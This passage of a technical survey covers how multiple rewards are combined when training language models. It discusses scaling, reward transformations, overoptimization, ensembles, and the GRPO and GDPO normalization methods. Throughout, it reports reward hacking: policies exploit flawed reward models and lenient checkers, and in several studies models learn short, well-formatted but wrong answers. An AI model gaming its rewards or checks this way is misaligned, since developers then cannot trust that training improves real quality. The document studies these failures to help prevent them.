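Whether a policy can meet a minimum score on an objective depends on the constant added to that objective's scores. In the A/B/C example, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), a minimum of 0.4 on objective 2 led to a mixture of 60% A and 40% B. Subtracting 1 from every score on objective 2 doesn't change how the responses compare on it, but they now score −1, 0 and −0.55, so no policy can reach the minimum. Rules that use the lower of two scores have the same problem, because a constant can change which score is lower.

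Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when combining several reward models for the same objective. If each model has its own constants, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. They added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two responses' scores in each pair towards zero. This makes the models comparable, but a score of zero still has no useful meaning. If both responses to a dangerous prompt are harmful, zero lies between the scores of two harmful responses.

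If annotators label each response on its own as acceptable or not, a score of zero can correspond to a 50% chance of being acceptable, whatever the prompt. A developer who wants to impose a minimum score is better off with these labels, or with comparisons against a fixed reference response.

### Equal weights on unequal scales

If the second reward model in the A/B/C example returned scores three times as large, A would still score (1, 0), but B would score (0, 3) and C would score (0.45, 1.35). With equal weights, their combined rewards would be 0.5, 1.5 and 0.9, so B would win instead of tying with A.

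On the original scale, the developer is applying weights of 0.5 and 1.5. Dividing both by two gives the effective weights, 0.25 and 0.75. With a KL penalty, the remaining factor of two has the same effect as halving β. The table uses β = 0.5 and the earlier reference policy, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Weights and scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, original scores | 21% | 21% | 58% |
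| Weights of 0.25 and 0.75, original scores | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| Equal weights, second score tripled | 7% | 49% | 44% |

Calibration removes part of this problem. A reward model is calibrated if annotators agree with its predicted preference 80% of the time when it assigns that preference a probability of 80%. Developers can get closer to this by multiplying all the model's scores by a constant chosen on held-out comparisons. Calibrated scores share a unit, the log-odds of a preference. Developers still have to choose weights that reflect how much each objective matters, because the log-odds don't measure that.

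Stretching a reward's scale unevenly can have effects that no change of weights could produce. Sun, Shen and Ton point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that any increasing transformation of a reward preserves the best response, so a developer who only wants the best of several candidates doesn't need the exact scores. This doesn't always hold when two rewards are transformed separately and then added. Replacing each score by its square root leaves A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1) but moves C to about (0.67, 0.67). C now has the highest sum, although no weighting of the original scores would have selected it.

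### Transforming rewards before adding them

If the choice of transformation matters this much, a developer needs a reason for choosing one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a definition of success: a response is good on objective i if an annotator would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ_ref(x)), where rᵢ_ref(x) is the reference's score. They replace each reward with the logarithm of that probability and add the results:

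u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ_ref(x))

Subtracting the reference's score removes the unknown constant. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so if judgements on different objectives are independent given the prompt and response, u is the log-probability that the response is good on every objective. Training with a KL penalty then favours responses that are good on all of them.

Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both objectives with one that beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The raw scores add up to about 4.39 for each, so the two responses tie under a plain sum. The products of their win rates are 0.81 and 0.45, so with β = 1 the transformed reward raises the odds of the balanced response relative to the other by a factor of 1.8.

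The transformation also limits the reward for being extremely good on one objective. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time, then with β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by ten. Training on the transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. This seems more sensible, since a reward model trained on noisy labels is unlikely to be accurate enough to tell the two apart.

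They tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models with 220 million parameters and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. For harmlessness alone, the reference was a stock refusal. For both objectives together, they set each reference at a chosen percentile of the starting model's own scores. The transformed sum did better than the best plain weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. The advantage was largest far from it, where models trained on raw scores had begun to exploit the reward models. Only subtracting the reference's score didn't change performance, as expected, because constants cancel. Applying the logarithm without subtracting the reference's score made performance worse.

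With this method, the developer still has to choose a trade-off, but does so by setting references instead of weights. A lower reference makes an objective easier to satisfy, so training moves on to the others sooner. The advantage over weights is that a developer can read a reference response and judge whether it is good enough.

### Random, systematic and shared errors

Even a perfectly scaled reward model makes errors, and their effect on training depends on the kind of error. *Random* errors have no pattern, so a response may score a little high or low by chance. *Systematic* errors follow some feature of the text, such as when a reward model gives extra points for length. An error is *shared* when several reward models make it on the same responses.

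Random errors mainly waste effort. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. When training selects for a higher score, the share of the gain that is real is

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in score is a gain in true quality. True quality keeps rising, though more slowly than the score, so this kind of noise alone can't explain why models eventually get worse.

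Systematic errors in a learned reward model can distort the policy trained on it. For example, if longer answers were better in nearly all the comparisons that annotators saw, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit. The policy can then produce answers far longer than any in the data.

Suppose the rare response D from the earlier example is worthless and its scores of (0.9, 0.9) are mistakes. At β = 0.5 the mistakes do little harm because the best policy almost never gives D, but at β = 0.01 the best policy almost always gives D.

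In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for training over time, in a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. Scoring a response wrongly has a negligible effect if the response is improbable enough at the start, and the longer the training run, the more improbable it has to be. They also find that some errors help. A policy can get stuck on mediocre responses that it already gives often, and scoring those responses too low can speed up progress towards better ones. The usual test of a reward model, how often it ranks pairs correctly, penalizes all these errors equally.

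### How far training can go before quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured the decline in 2022, with a design that later work often copied. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they replaced them with the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy by PPO on each proxy's score, mostly without a KL penalty. During this training, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

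If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The first hardly depended on the size of the proxy, while b was smaller for larger proxies, which a policy could therefore optimise for longer. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early: it ended training nearer the start but didn't give a better gold score at the same divergence. They warn that this last result may be sensitive to the training settings.

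The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the peak is at d ≈ 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106. With b = 0.4, it is at d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. A modest difference in b between two reward models can therefore change the KL divergence at the peak by a factor of about five.

Suppose a single run trains on both rewards and each true objective follows its own curve. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, but it is a natural extension of their formula.

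| KL divergence | True objective 1 (b = 0.3) | True objective 2 (b = 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.46 | 1.79 (peak) | 2.13 |
| 50 | 2.92 | 1.54 | 2.23 |
| 106 | 3.09 (peak) | 0.69 | 1.89 |
| 148 | 3.05 | 0 | 1.52 |

By the time objective 1 reaches its peak, objective 2 has lost more than 60% of its gain. Their average is highest at a divergence of about 41, where objective 2 is already getting worse and objective 1 is still improving. No stopping point is best for both, and the reward models' scores for both objectives may rise throughout.

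Overoptimizing a learned reward model breaks MORL's usual assumption that utility never falls when an objective's score rises. Utility may well rise with real helpfulness, but past the point where real helpfulness peaks, utility falls as the helpfulness score rises. A policy that dominates another on both reward models can therefore be worse on both true objectives, so a Pareto front computed with the reward models used in training may consist of policies that nobody should want.

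### Turning points that depend on each other

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024; preprint 2023) studied this problem with two rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how much its wording overlapped with the real reply, and the other measured whether its line had the same intent as that reply, such as asking a question. As a substitute for true quality, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity.

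Training on either of the two rewards alone first raised true quality and then lowered it. A surface fitted to predict quality from both rewards peaked at different reward values from those at which quality began to fall when each reward was used alone. The point beyond which raising one reward stopped improving quality therefore depended on the level of the other.

Their best method set each reward's target value at the joint turning point, then kept the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while holding the rewards at those targets. Lagrange multipliers served as learned weights. The method beat PPO with tuned fixed weights and held up better when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did targets found for each reward separately.

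Training a model to reach a score and then stop makes sense here because the score is trustworthy only up to a point. The same instruction would look strange in MORL, where a user who wants water for irrigation has no reason to refuse more unless it comes at the expense of another objective. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from one small model on one task, neither reward came from human comparisons, and true quality was defined by a set of formulas. The surface also came from runs that each trained on a single reward, so its peak was a prediction, although the later results support it.

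The method needs some access to true quality to find the targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted it to a single reward based on a language model by training several PPO agents without a penalty, comparing them with a gold model, and keeping the most conservative turning point. Finding even one target this way takes a lot of training, and with several objectives the search has to cover combinations of targets.

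### Several reward models for one objective

A developer can also train several reward models for the same objective and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, then when one scores a response too highly, the others should not. The scores in such an *ensemble* all estimate the same quantity, so the lowest is a cautious estimate, whereas using the lower of a helpfulness score and a safety score expresses a preference about how to balance two objectives.

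In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) copied the gold-model design and trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained some policies on the lowest of the five scores and others on the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. With PPO, both rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without reducing performance. With a single reward model, removing over-optimisation required a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

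Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after using real human preferences. They pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All did about equally well on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more and more about the outputs of a policy trained on one of them. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles that shared a pretrained model. When each method chose the best of 64 summaries, the separately pretrained ensemble's choices beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble that shared a pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

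Some errors survived because every reward model in the ensemble made them. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. When models were trained to summarize using human preferences, their summaries doubled in length. This is probably because the reward models extrapolate in the same direction when the text no longer resembles their training data, so they agree and the disagreement penalty has no effect.

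More recent work tries to correct the reward model where the policy exploits it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model against a policy that picks the highest-scoring responses, lowering their scores while still fitting the human comparisons. Gao and colleagues favour collecting fresh comparisons during training, which adds information that no combination of existing models has. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still describes strong optimisation as turning small flaws in a reward into systematic exploitation.

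### Rewards that a program checks

Programmed checkers avoid many of these difficulties. Their results don't depend on an annotator's mood, and 0 means fail and 1 means pass for every prompt. The average score is therefore a pass rate, so a floor of 0.4 requires at least 40% of responses to pass. Taking the lowest of several scores also makes sense. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) does this for format, length and diversity, so a response earns a reward only if it passes all three.

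In this respect, programmed rewards make language model training more like ordinary MORL. They are still proxies, however, and may mark a wrong solution as correct. Shang and colleagues note that a maths checker usually does not check the intermediate steps and may misread the final answer, and that unit tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) improves on the gold-model design by using tasks where a program can determine the true reward exactly. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model on seven deliberately damaged checkers, each with a fault at a different stage, while the exact checker scores every response in the background. The policy learned to exploit checkers that were too lenient. One of them led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every repetition of the experiment, and the difference was statistically significant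 in most. A second lenient checker, with a different structure, reduced true reward even more.

If a checker is inexact, a developer may not notice that its reward is rising while correctness falls. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse when this happens. They show that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that the checker accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing correct ones. Their solution is to audit some responses independently and use the results to correct the training signal. In their experiments, auditing only part of the responses was enough to reduce accepted errors and raise correctness.

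### Whether several rewards restrain or compound each other's errors

A second objective can act as a check on the first. Suppose again that D is worthless. The alternatives are A and B, which each have a combined reward of 0.5 under equal weights, and C, which has the highest minimum, 0.45.

| Scores that D receives | Average of the two | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong: (0.9, 0.9) | 0.9, D wins | 0.9, D wins |
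| First wrong: (0.9, 0) | 0.45, D loses to A and B | 0, D loses to C |
| First very wrong: (3, 0) | 1.5, D wins | 0, D loses to C |

When two reward scores are averaged, an accurate second score protects against a moderate error in the first but not a large one. Taking the minimum protects against both, as long as the zeros of the two scales are comparable. Neither rule helps when both reward models make the same mistake. The transformation by Wang and colleagues limits how much a very high score can contribute, so the protection it gives falls between that of the average and the minimum.

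For random errors, the formula for the real share of a gain extends to two rewards. Let V be the variance of each true quality across responses and E the variance of each error, with errors independent of quality. Let κ be the correlation between the two qualities and ρ the correlation between the two errors. With equal weights, the real share becomes

V(1 + κ) / [V(1 + κ) + E(1 + ρ)]

Combining the rewards therefore helps when the errors are less correlated than the qualities, and hurts when they are more correlated. If V equals E, the share for a single reward is 50%. It rises to 60% for two qualities that tend to go together (κ = 0.5) and have unrelated errors. It drops to 25% if the qualities conflict (κ = −0.5) and the errors have a common source (ρ = 0.5). Helpfulness and harmlessness can easily fall into the second case, because the true differences partly cancel while a length bonus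 shared by both rewards adds up.

Reward models can also have opposite biases. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, training for summary quality made summaries too long, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. Combining the two rewards might keep the length reasonable if the biases were of similar strength, but the experiments used separate datasets and never combined the rewards.

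Recent work on programmed rewards has mostly found compounding, even when each reward works as intended. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on equally weighted rewards for a correct maths answer, good format and controlled length. Within five updates of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%, because the model had learned to give short, well-formatted answers that were wrong. Across three benchmarks, this training cut the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 55.9% to 37.5%, but it raised that of a weaker starting model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, from 8.5% to 15.9%.

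*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why an easy reward can displace a hard one. Suppose a quick guess is always short and is right 10% of the time, while a careful answer is right 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. If being right and being short each earn one point, the guess averages 1.1 points and the careful answer 1.01. A developer who values correctness nine times as much as brevity, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, would prefer the careful answer by 0.83 to 0.19. In MORL terms, the plain sum is the wrong utility function. The paper makes a different point, that MORL treats the stated objectives as the things that matter, whereas in its setting the true goal is unknown and being Pareto optimal on the stated rewards isn't enough.

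In their experiments, Qwen3-4B wrote answers of about nine tokens when trained with a bonus for answers under 200 tokens. It solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63% when trained on correctness alone. Giving the bonus a tenth of the weight didn't help, partly because GRPO's normalisation enlarges small differences in reward when no response in the group is correct. The model still guessed when only answers that were both short and correct were rewarded, which shows that a sensible utility function doesn't guarantee that training will find its best policy.

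Giving the brevity bonus only to correct answers did work, with correct but long answers still receiving half the full reward. The model then solved 58% of problems, with answers 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Gating suits a reward like brevity, which has little value in a wrong answer. It is harder to justify for helpfulness and safety, since each matters in its own right.

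The gate is also only as reliable as the reward that controls it. Li, Woo and colleagues choose that reward by training briefly on each one separately and taking the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. They reason that exploiting a flaw usually requires unusual behaviour. This method picked correctness in every setting they tried, but their extra rewards were artificial and easy to exploit. A reward model that mildly favours confident, slightly longer answers might move the policy very little and still be wrong.

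## Training on several rewards in one run

Even with accurate rewards and sensible weights, training can make a model briefer and worse at maths. This is partly because of how the training algorithm turns each response's reward vector into one number that raises or lowers the response's probability. Most MORL theory leaves out this step because the overall scale of the rewards rarely matters there. GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt, and the result depends on whether it does so before or after adding them up.

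### Adding first or normalising first

The usual method is to add the rewards together before normalizing them. GRPO computes a response's advantage by summing its rewards, subtracting the group's mean total, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's totals.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that this loses information. Suppose a group has two responses, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and the standard deviation both double, and the advantages come out the same. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version in the earlier example of four maths answers.)

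Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

advantage = (r₁ − mean₁) / std₁ + … + (r_d − mean_d) / std_d

A reward that is the same for the whole group contributes nothing. GDPO then normalises the sums again across the whole batch of prompts, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. The table leaves out this step.

| Rewards of the two responses | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
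|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −1.4142 and 1.4142 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GDPO pushes twice as hard when one response wins on both rewards. Two responses that each earn a different reward still tie.

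Liu and colleagues say that GDPO can break such ties in a group of three, but it doesn't break the tie in their example if the rewards have equal weights. The first two responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no learning signal. GDPO gives none either, because the first reward contributes 0.577, 0.577 and −1.155 to the three advantages and the second contributes the same numbers with opposite signs. Breaking this tie requires unequal weights or a third reward.

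Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), who train image-captioning models at Apple, prove in *BalCapRLa* that under GRPO a response's rewards affect its advantage only through their weighted sum, whatever the other responses are. They treat this as a weakness, but it isn't obviously one. If the weighted sum is the right utility function, two responses with the same sum are equally good, and an algorithm that gives them different advantages is optimising something else.

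GDPO optimises a different objective from the weighted sum the developer chose, because dividing a reward by its standard deviation within a group has the same effect as dividing its weight by that number. A reward that hardly varies within a group therefore counts for more, and the effective weights differ from prompt to prompt and change as the model learns. This may still be an improvement, since developers often choose equal weights only because they don't know which weights would be better. Ye and colleagues report that normalising each reward separately worked better than GRPO on their three rewards, which score a caption's accuracy, its coverage of the image and its prose.

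As further evidence, Liu and colleagues count the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO can produce more, and the gap grows with the size of the group and the number of rewards. The experiments are better evidence than this count, which means little by itself because adding random noise to the rewards would also raise it.

### Tool use, mathematics and code

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call outside programs, using 4,000 examples with four responses each. One reward was 0 or 1, depending on the format of the output. The other ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the model's calls matched the correct ones. They evaluated the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of this skill, and averaged the results over five runs.

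| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The second row shows the results of a simpler fix, leaving out the division. Totals of 0 and 2 then give larger advantages than totals of 0 and 1, but the model never learned the format.

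This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of losing information, because GDPO also removes an imbalance between the two rewards. In a plain sum, the reward for correct calls can vary six times as much as the one for format. GRPO with a larger weight on format might have closed some of the gap.

The mathematics experiment avoids this problem because both of its rewards are 0 or 1. One is given for a correct answer and the other for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Training used 40,000 competition problems and 16 responses per problem. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult American school contest. "Too long" is the share of responses over 4,000 tokens.

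| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, GDPO did better than GRPO on both objectives for all three models, although every model was less accurate than before training. At least 71% of each model's AIME responses had been over the length limit before training, so the drop in accuracy is largely due to making responses shorter. On the other four benchmarks, GDPO always had fewer overlong responses, but GRPO was slightly more accurate in four of the twelve comparisons. When the smallest model was trained with either method, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dipped. Correctness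 then recovered, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

The coding experiment used DeepSeek-R1-7B. With two rewards, for passing tests and for brevity, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on all four benchmarks, with about the same share of overlong responses. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, and GDPO did better on the other two objectives. On CodeContests, for example, 15.8% of GDPO's responses were overlong, compared with 19.3% of GRPO's, and 2.5% of its programs were faulty, compared with 3.9%.

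### Weights on an easy reward

Since training seemed to favor brevity over correctness, Liu and colleagues tried lowering the weight on the length reward. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong responses on AIME barely changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one objective is much easier than the other.

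The weighted sum itself may be partly responsible, as with the quick guess in the previous section. Suppose a long answer to some problem is right 50% of the time and a short one 30% of the time. With a weight of w on length, the long answer averages 0.5 points and the short one 0.3 + w. The short answer therefore scores higher whenever w is above 0.2, as it is for all four weights. With a weight of 0.25, the long answer scores higher only on problems where its accuracy is more than 25 percentage points above the short one's. A model that keeps its answers short under these weights may just be maximising the stated reward.

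Their remedy is the gate described in the previous section, which gives a response the length reward only if it is also correct. The short answer then averages 0.3 × (1 + w), which is 0.6 at w = 1 and 0.45 at w = 0.5, so halving the weight now makes the long answer the better choice. On a problem that only long answers ever solve, short answers earn no reward.

The gate raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% for the untrained model. It also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose to only 53.3%, and the share of overlong responses rose to 29.2%. With the gate, lowering the weight on the length reward steadily increased the share of overlong responses, as a developer would expect.

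### One failure in a group of sixteen

Normalising each reward separately causes a problem late in training. When nearly every response satisfies the easy reward, the few that fail it receive a large penalty. Suppose 15 of 16 responses pass a length check and score 1, while one fails and scores 0. The mean is 0.9375 and the sample standard deviation is 0.25, so the check subtracts 3.75 from the failing response's advantage and adds 0.25 to each of the others.

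If eight of the 16 had passed, the contributions would have been about +0.97 and −0.97. The squared contributions sum to 15 in both cases, as they do for any reward that varies within the group. A check that only one response fails therefore has as much influence on that prompt as one that half the responses fail, but it loses all its influence once that response also passes.

Suppose that eight of the 16 answers are also correct, and that the one overlong response is among them.

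| Response | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | −0.85 | −0.72 |

GRPO discourages the overlong correct answer as much as a short wrong one. GDPO discourages it almost four times as much as the short wrong one, although the developer gave both rewards the same weight. This emphasis on rare failures may be welcome if the check measures something essential, such as safety, but it seems excessive for a length limit.

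Emphasizing rare failures is riskier when the check makes mistakes. If a format checker wrongly rejects responses at random, the large negative advantages fall on good and bad answers alike, which adds noise to training without pushing the model in a consistent direction. If it always rejects one unusual but valid layout, GDPO will strongly discourage that layout. Even with a pass rate of 99%, about 15% of groups of 16 responses contain at least one failure.

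### How a total can rise while one objective falls

Lu and Jiang's covariance law, introduced earlier for averages over prompts, explains more generally why objectives fall. The derivation starts with one prompt and a small training step. The ideal step moves to the policy that maximizes the expected combined score minus a KL penalty for departing from the current policy. This step multiplies each response's probability by exp(η · s), where s is the response's combined score and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

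For small η, exp(η · s) is close to 1 + η · s, and the rescaling divides by about 1 + η · s̄, where s̄ is the current average score. The new probability is therefore about

p(y) · [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)]

Multiplying by an objective's reward r, summing over responses and subtracting the old average gives

change in the average of r ≈ η · Cov(r, s)

The objective therefore rises if the covariance is positive and falls if it is negative. For a weighted sum of two rewards, the covariance for the first is

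Cov(r₁, s) = w₁ · Var(r₁) + w₂ · Cov(r₁, r₂)

Suppose the first reward has variance 0.04, the second has variance 0.25, and their covariance is −0.06. The table shows the change in each objective, divided by η.

| Weight on objective 1 | Change in objective 1 | Change in objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.010 | +0.095 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.064 |
| 0.7 | +0.010 | +0.033 |
| 0.9 | +0.030 | −0.029 |

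At equal weights, the second reward varies so much more than the first that it largely determines which responses have a high combined score, and the first objective falls. The first objective rises when the first reward's weight exceeds 0.6, and both objectives rise when that weight is between 0.6 and about 0.81, so the decline at equal weights isn't a necessary trade-off in this case.

The law also shows why GDPO helps with two rewards. The standard deviations here are 0.2 and 0.5, and dividing by them has the same effect as weights of about 0.71 and 0.29, which lie inside that range. For any two equally weighted rewards, separate normalisation makes both covariances positive unless the rewards are perfectly opposed. This isn't guaranteed with three rewards. If accuracy has a correlation of −0.6 with both brevity and clarity, their combined effect outweighs that of the accuracy reward,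 and accuracy falls.

The covariances depend on the model's current responses, so they change during training. For example, brevity and accuracy may rise together while the model is cutting repetition, but not once it starts to cut the reasoning. Lu and Jiang also prove a version of the law for algorithms that limit each update, such as PPO and GRPO. This version holds as long as the limit removes only a small part of the update.

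### Nine algorithms on the same task

Lu and Jiang then tested whether better algorithms avoid the problem, using nine methods from multi-task learning and multi-objective optimisation. Five combine rewards: fixed weights, Lagrange multipliers, a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarisation, the dynamic weighting by gradients described earlier, and PAMA. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, adjust the balance between objectives during training, based on each objective's gradient or recent progress.

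The main task was again maths, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Lu and Jiang define *cross-objective interference* as a fall in one objective from its peak, by more than 15% of its range and by more than ordinary noise, while another objective improves. They ran the nine methods and their own, COVER, on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell.

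The choice of model mattered more than the algorithm. Eighteen of the 19 cases involved the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other was the fixed-weight run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base mentioned earlier. Larger models showed a similar split. Under the same procedure, accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B-Base.

Reinforcement learning can be unstable with a single reward too, so they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on one objective at a time.

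| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Drop from peak accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Conciseness only | 0 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

Most of the drop therefore comes from the additional rewards, but the definition of conciseness probably makes the drop worse. A response earns that reward if it is shorter than the average of all the responses sampled so far in training. Whenever the model shortens its answers, this average falls and the next answers have to be shorter still. Liu and colleagues' fixed limit of 4,000 tokens does not tighten in this way. The falling threshold may also explain the most extreme result, on news summaries, where the average length fell from 44 tokens to about four and coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054. How often interference occurs with less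 aggressive rewards is still unknown.

The covariance law explained some of the declines. On an instruction-following test, Lu and Jiang used a word count of up to 150 as a crude measure of helpfulness. Helpfulness covaried negatively with the combined score on 42% of prompts, and it fell slightly while instruction-following improved. But maths accuracy and the summaries' coverage also fell, even though negative covariances were very rare for them.

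They attribute these mismatches to the law describing only a single step. That can't be the whole explanation, since an objective that rises at every step also rises overall. The actual updates must have differed from the ideal ones, possibly because the model shares its parameters between prompts. If no sampled answer to a hard problem is correct, accuracy has zero covariance there, and only brevity and clarity affect the update. The model may then also learn to answer briefly on problems it could have solved with more reasoning.

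### Why older theories don't settle the matter

Researchers in multi-task learning usually attribute the difficulty of training on several objectives to conflicting gradients, where an update that improves one objective makes another worse. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between the gradients on three models and found little conflict. The gradients mostly pointed in similar directions at first and later became nearly unrelated. Other theories assume convex problems or were developed for supervised learning, where the training data stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own training data, so each update changes the responses used for the next one.

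As an alternative, they study when training on a combined score should reach the best possible value V*. Their result has the form

½ · ‖gradient of V‖² ≥ μ · (V* − V)

where V is the current value. If μ is positive, training can't stall far from the optimum, because the gradient there is large. The constant μ is larger when the model already gives the best response a high probability, when that response has a high score, and when the contributions of its tokens to the gradient reinforce each other. A model with a small μ might get stuck on responses that satisfy only the easy objectives.

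This is a plausible reason for models to differ, but it doesn't predict which ones will show interference. Any particular long solution usually has a tiny probability, which makes μ negative, and then the theorem gives no guarantee. Lu and Jiang say that some of the quantities would take far too much computation for modern models, and they see the result mainly as an explanatory framework. It is therefore still unclear why Qwen3 models are less prone to interference than Qwen2.5 models.

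### Raising a weight when its objective stops benefiting

After each update, COVER, Lu and Jiang's own method, estimates how strongly each reward covaries with the advantages and averages this over recent batches. If the average is below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight. It never lowers a weight directly, and it needs no separate gradients, so it adds almost no overhead.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER's highest tested target reduced the drop in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. Answers grew from 116 tokens to 189, and the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. On programming problems, the drop in the pass rate shrank from 0.141 to 0.090, and conciseness again fell somewhat. COVER did about as well as fixed weights when all objectives were already improving under those weights.

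COVER helped most at targets of 0.20 and above. The covariance for accuracy never reached those targets, so the controller raised the weight on accuracy at every step rather than adjusting it up and down. In the best case, that weight rose from 33% to 74% of the total. A lower target of 0.15, within the usual range of the covariance, didn't help. A simple schedule that shifts weight towards accuracy might do as well, but the maths experiments didn't include one.

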